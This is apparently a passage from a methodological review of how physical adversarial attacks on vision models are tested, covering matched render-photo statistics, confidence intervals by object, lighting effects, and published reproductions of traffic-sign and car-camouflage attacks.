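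Overall success rates can hide poor agreement between renders and photographs, even when the photographs are matched to the renders. *AdvScene* defines consistency as 100% minus the difference between the success rates on renders and photographs. Pasting a flat patch onto a render scored 93.54% by that measure, even though the method was badly wrong for close, steep views. Errors in the opposite direction at other angles and distances offset those errors in the overall rates.

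### Reporting all four outcomes

The next table uses invented data to show what a full report could look like. Researchers photograph each of 60 objects from an ordinary pose, a random pose and the pose that the search selected. Each row includes one photograph and one matching render of every object.

| Pose (invented data) | Both fail ($a$) | Only the render fails ($b$) | Only the photograph fails ($c$) | Neither fails ($d$) | Failure rate on renders | Failure rate on photographs |
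|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 54 | 8% | 7% |
| Random | 15 | 7 | 5 | 33 | 37% | 33% |
| Adversarial | 38 | 14 | 2 | 6 | 87% | 67% |

McNemar's test checks whether the two failure rates differ by more than chance would explain. It ignores the pairs that agree, because they add equally to both rates. If renders and photographs had the same true failure rate, each disagreement would be equally likely to fall in $b$ or $c$, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is

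$$p=\min\left\{1,\;2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}\right\}$$

In the adversarial row, 14 of the 16 disagreements are false findings. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time, so the renders very probably overstate the failure rate. A confidence interval shows by how much. The approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

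which gives 20 percentage points, with a range of 8 to 32.

For the random poses, the p-value is 0.77, so there is no clear evidence that the two rates differ. The renders may still be unreliable, because the interval runs from −8 to 15 points and the render and photograph disagree for 12 of the 60 objects. McNemar's test can't detect errors that cancel out, so a paper should also report the share of pairs that disagree, $(b+c)/n$.

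The random row is also the better guide to missed failures. At those poses, the classifier failed on 20 photographs, and 5 of those failures did not appear in the renders. The adversarial row has only two, but the search chose poses where the classifier fails on the render, and few missed failures can occur at such poses.

Comparing the photographs down the last column separates the effect of viewpoint from the effect of rendering. The failure rate rises from 7% at ordinary poses to 33% at random ones and 67% at adversarial ones. Unusual angles in general therefore account for about 27 points, and the search for adversarial poses adds another 33. Rendering errors cannot inflate either figure, because both come only from photographs.

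McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, so each object contributes only one pair per row. If someone filmed a single chair and counted 100 neighbouring frames as 100 false findings, the p-value would be about $10^{-30}$, even though all the evidence came from one object. With several photographs of each object, the researcher can calculate the difference between the two failure rates for each object and analyse those differences.

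### Counting objects instead of frames

The phone-video test by Dong and colleagues shows how much this matters. ResNet-50 failed on an average of 84.4% of its 800 frames, which came from eight objects. If the frames were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.844\times0.156}{800}}\approx 2.5\text{ percentage points}$$

and the true rate would probably lie between 82% and 87%. But the frames aren't independent. Almost all the variation is between the orange, which never failed, and the other seven objects, whose failure rates ranged from 81% to 100%.

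The standard deviation of the eight objects' failure rates is 34.7 points, so the standard error of their average is $34.7/\sqrt{8} = 12.3$ points. That is almost ten times the 1.3 points calculated by treating all 800 frames as independent. The 800 frames therefore give about as precise an estimate as nine independent frames would.

A simpler analysis counts an object as a success if most of its frames fail. That gives seven successes out of eight, with an exact 95% interval of about 47% to 99.7% for the true rate among objects of this kind. Even eight successes out of eight would give a lower limit of only 63%. The larger test on digital objects had 91 successes out of 100, which gives a much narrower interval of about 84% to 96%.

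More frames of each object would hardly have reduced the standard error. If the differences between objects stayed the same, five independent frames of each would have raised it only from 12.3 to 12.5 points. Spreading the same 800 frames over 160 objects would have reduced it to about 2.8. A researcher with limited time would therefore do better to photograph more objects, with fewer frames of each.

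These intervals also assume that the objects are a random sample from a larger group. If the researchers chose objects they expected to fail, or left out ones that reconstructed badly, the intervals don't apply to objects in general. No calculation can correct for this unless the paper explains how they chose the objects.

### Testing an altered object under different conditions

An adversarial texture requires the strongest and most expensive check, which is to photograph a physical object under varied light, distance and background. A full test could photograph an altered and an unaltered copy in every combination of three lighting conditions, three distances and three backgrounds. This takes 54 photographs from one angle and covers only one object.

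The unaltered copy matters because detectors also miss ordinary objects. *REAP* (2022), a traffic-sign benchmark by Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, adds digital patches to street photographs and counts an attack as successful only if the detector found the sign without the patch. In one test, Faster R-CNN missed 50.5% of the signs with small patches and 20.2% without them, and the attack success rate was 39.2%. When an object has several photographs, one can instead subtract its failure rate without the patch from its failure rate with it, as *AdvScene* does.

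Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, tested camouflage on a whole car, a Peugeot 307. They enlarged a pattern designed for a different car model, printed it on matte film and wrapped the car in it. Their daytime test used 394 photographs, including some of the car before it was wrapped. In simulation, the camouflage had raised YOLOv5's miss rate from 28.8% to 59.5%. On the real car, the rate rose only from 3.9% to 17.0%, and for the newer YOLO11 from 4.4% to 7.4%.

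This effect is much weaker than the one Lou and colleagues reported for their full-size car. But Lou and colleagues designed their pattern for the car they tested, while Di and colleagues had to stretch and crop theirs to fit. The detectors also differed, and with only one car in each experiment, it's impossible to say which result is more typical.

Installing the film took about a week, so Di and colleagues couldn't match the photographs taken before and after installation. They also took 200 photographs of the wrapped car in fading light. The table shows the miss rates for the three detectors they tested in both conditions.

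| Detector | Plain car, daytime | Camouflaged car, daytime | Camouflaged car, evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.9% | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.6% | 10.4% | 0.5% |
| SSD | 14.1% | 12.7% | 0.0% |

Di and colleagues conclude that dim light weakens the camouflage because the camera records less of its fine detail. That is plausible, but Faster R-CNN and SSD detected the camouflaged car in the evening more often than the plain car in daylight, so the evening photographs may have shown the car from easier positions. Evening photographs of the plain car would have distinguished between the two explanations. There are also no matching photographs of the plain car for the 26 drone photographs in which detectors called the wrapped car a "snowboard" or a "cell phone". That comparison is needed because detectors often fail on ordinary cars seen from above, as *ComplicitSplat* found with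 YOLOv8.

Recolouring a photograph digitally is a poor substitute for changing the light. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) placed a printed patch in an indoor scene and compared real changes with digital imitations. Rotating or resizing the patch had similar effects in both versions, although the digital patch was stronger. When they changed the colour of the lamp, YOLOv3's mean average precision was 0.40. When they instead used a small neural network to choose the digital colour change that best matched the lamp, it was 0.14, which made the patch look far more effective than it was.

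Brightness caused a similar error. The printed patch stopped working once the light was strong enough to overexpose the image, while the digital patch worked at every brightness. These results come from a single scene with six objects, though Schack and colleagues repeated the lighting tests with a second camera. They suggest devoting more of a physical test to real changes of light than to small rotations, which are easier to simulate.

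*The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested a traffic-sign attack by photographing printed copies of original and altered signs, but it notes that the A4 copies were much smaller than real signs. A small sign nearby can fill as many pixels as a full-size sign farther away, but the background, focus and light will differ. A paper should therefore give both the object's distance from the camera and its width in pixels.

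Researchers can find where an attack loses strength by testing the same pattern digitally and physically. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compares patches designed and applied digitally, designed digitally but applied physically, and designed and applied physically. Because the first two are both designed digitally, a difference between them shows the effect of applying the patch physically. The equivalent test for a radiance field compares renders and photographs of the same printed pattern at the same poses.

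### Whether simple simulations predict realistic results

Physical tests are expensive, so researchers often compare many attacks in simulation. *PADetBench* (2024) tests 23 physical attacks and 48 object detectors this way because strictly aligned images are hard to capture in the real world. The journal version, *PADetBench* (2025), reports more than 8,000 evaluations. This comparison is fair because every attack faces the same conditions, but the ranking is useful only if it also holds on real objects.

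Hingun and colleagues tested whether a simple simulation predicts results in more realistic scenes. The simple version places a drawing of a traffic sign at a random position on a background and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. The realistic version uses signs in street photographs and adjusts each digital patch to the sign's angle and lighting. The whole benchmark covers 14,651 signs. The table shows success rates for patches 10 inches square, and its last three rows are for detectors trained on images with adversarial patches as a defence.

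| Detector | Success on drawn signs | Success on signs in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, with defence | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF, with defence | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO, with defence | 22.6% | 0.1% |

The simple simulation overstated the attack's success rate for every detector, and it could also mislead someone choosing between them. The defended YOLOF looked as vulnerable as the undefended Faster R-CNN on drawn signs, but the attack succeeded against YOLOF only a third as often on signs in photographs. The two success rates had no clear relationship across types of sign, so a tester couldn't correct the simple results by subtracting a fixed amount.

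Each column uses patches designed for its own kind of image. Hingun and colleagues also took patches designed on drawn signs and added them to the photographs, which is closer to using a simulator-designed attack in the real world. Against the three defended detectors, these patches succeeded on 2.7%, 12.2% and 0.4% of signs.

Lighting explains a large part of the difference. Without the lighting adjustment, the success rate in the realistic version rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Correcting the patch's perspective had a smaller effect. This agrees with the lamp experiment by Schack and colleagues, and it is a concern for radiance fields with baked-in lighting, which can show an object from the correct angle but with the wrong lighting.

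*REAP* is still a simulation, because nobody printed the patches for the main tests. To check how realistic the simulated patches were, Hingun and colleagues took 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a printed patch, then added a digital patch to each clean photograph. The digital patch's corners were typically about one pixel from the real ones, and its typical colour error was 0.11, or about 28 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. These measurements describe only the image, so comparing the detectors' outputs on the same 44 pairs would test the benchmark's success rates more directly.

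### Attempts to reproduce published attacks

Other researchers can repeat a physical test only if they can recreate the attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to recreate three attacks that make traffic signs undetectable (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024). None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues worked from the papers and consulted those teams.

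| Attack | Success rate in the original paper | Success rate when reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

Two of the attacks reproduced closely, but SIB did 24 points better than in the original paper. Wang and colleagues think this is most likely due to differences in the set-up, such as the settings used to generate the attack. A difference of that size between two papers may therefore be weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

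Wang and colleagues then tested the attacks on four car models sold in 2023 and 2024. They drove each car towards the signs three times for every combination of attack, sign and source model. The cars recognised the unaltered signs on every run. Of 30 combinations with an attack, 28 never worked and 2 worked all three times, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when attacks were used on models they were not designed for.

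The average over all combinations is much more reliable than any single result. With zero successes in three runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 71%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources for the 30 or more runs per combination that a proper analysis might need.

Some of the difference comes from how the cars use their detectors. Three of the four models kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after detecting it for one second, and cleared it only after driving past. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An attack that works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments will work at all ten only 35% of the time. A success rate over video frames can therefore greatly overstate the effect on a car, even if every frame is a real photograph.

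*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still reports lower success rates in physical tests than in simulation. In physical tests with camouflage on a 1:18 model car, success rates ranged from 65.71% to 72.76% across three groups of recognition models. The paper attributes the decline mainly to CARLA scenes that don't match the physical test site. Researchers could check this explanation with a radiance field of that site. If the scenery is responsible, the success rate on renders of the site should be closer to the rate on photographs than the CARLA rate is.

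### What a paper should report

A paper that claims a failure found on renders also affects real objects should give readers:

- how the researchers chose the objects, how many they started with, which ones they dropped, and which ones the attack failed on;
- how many photographs they used for each reconstruction, where the cameras stood, and how far each adversarial pose was from the nearest one;
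- how many renders the search examined, and the limits on the camera or texture;
- all four outcomes for matched renders and photographs, at ordinary, random and adversarial poses;
- confidence intervals that count objects, with the number of frames given separately;
- results for the unaltered object in the same light, at the same distances and on the same backgrounds;
- the printer, material, camera, object size and lighting for any physical attack;
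- the result for the complete system as well as for single images, if the paper makes a claim about a car or robot;
- the code, photographs, camera poses and renders, including those from failed attempts.
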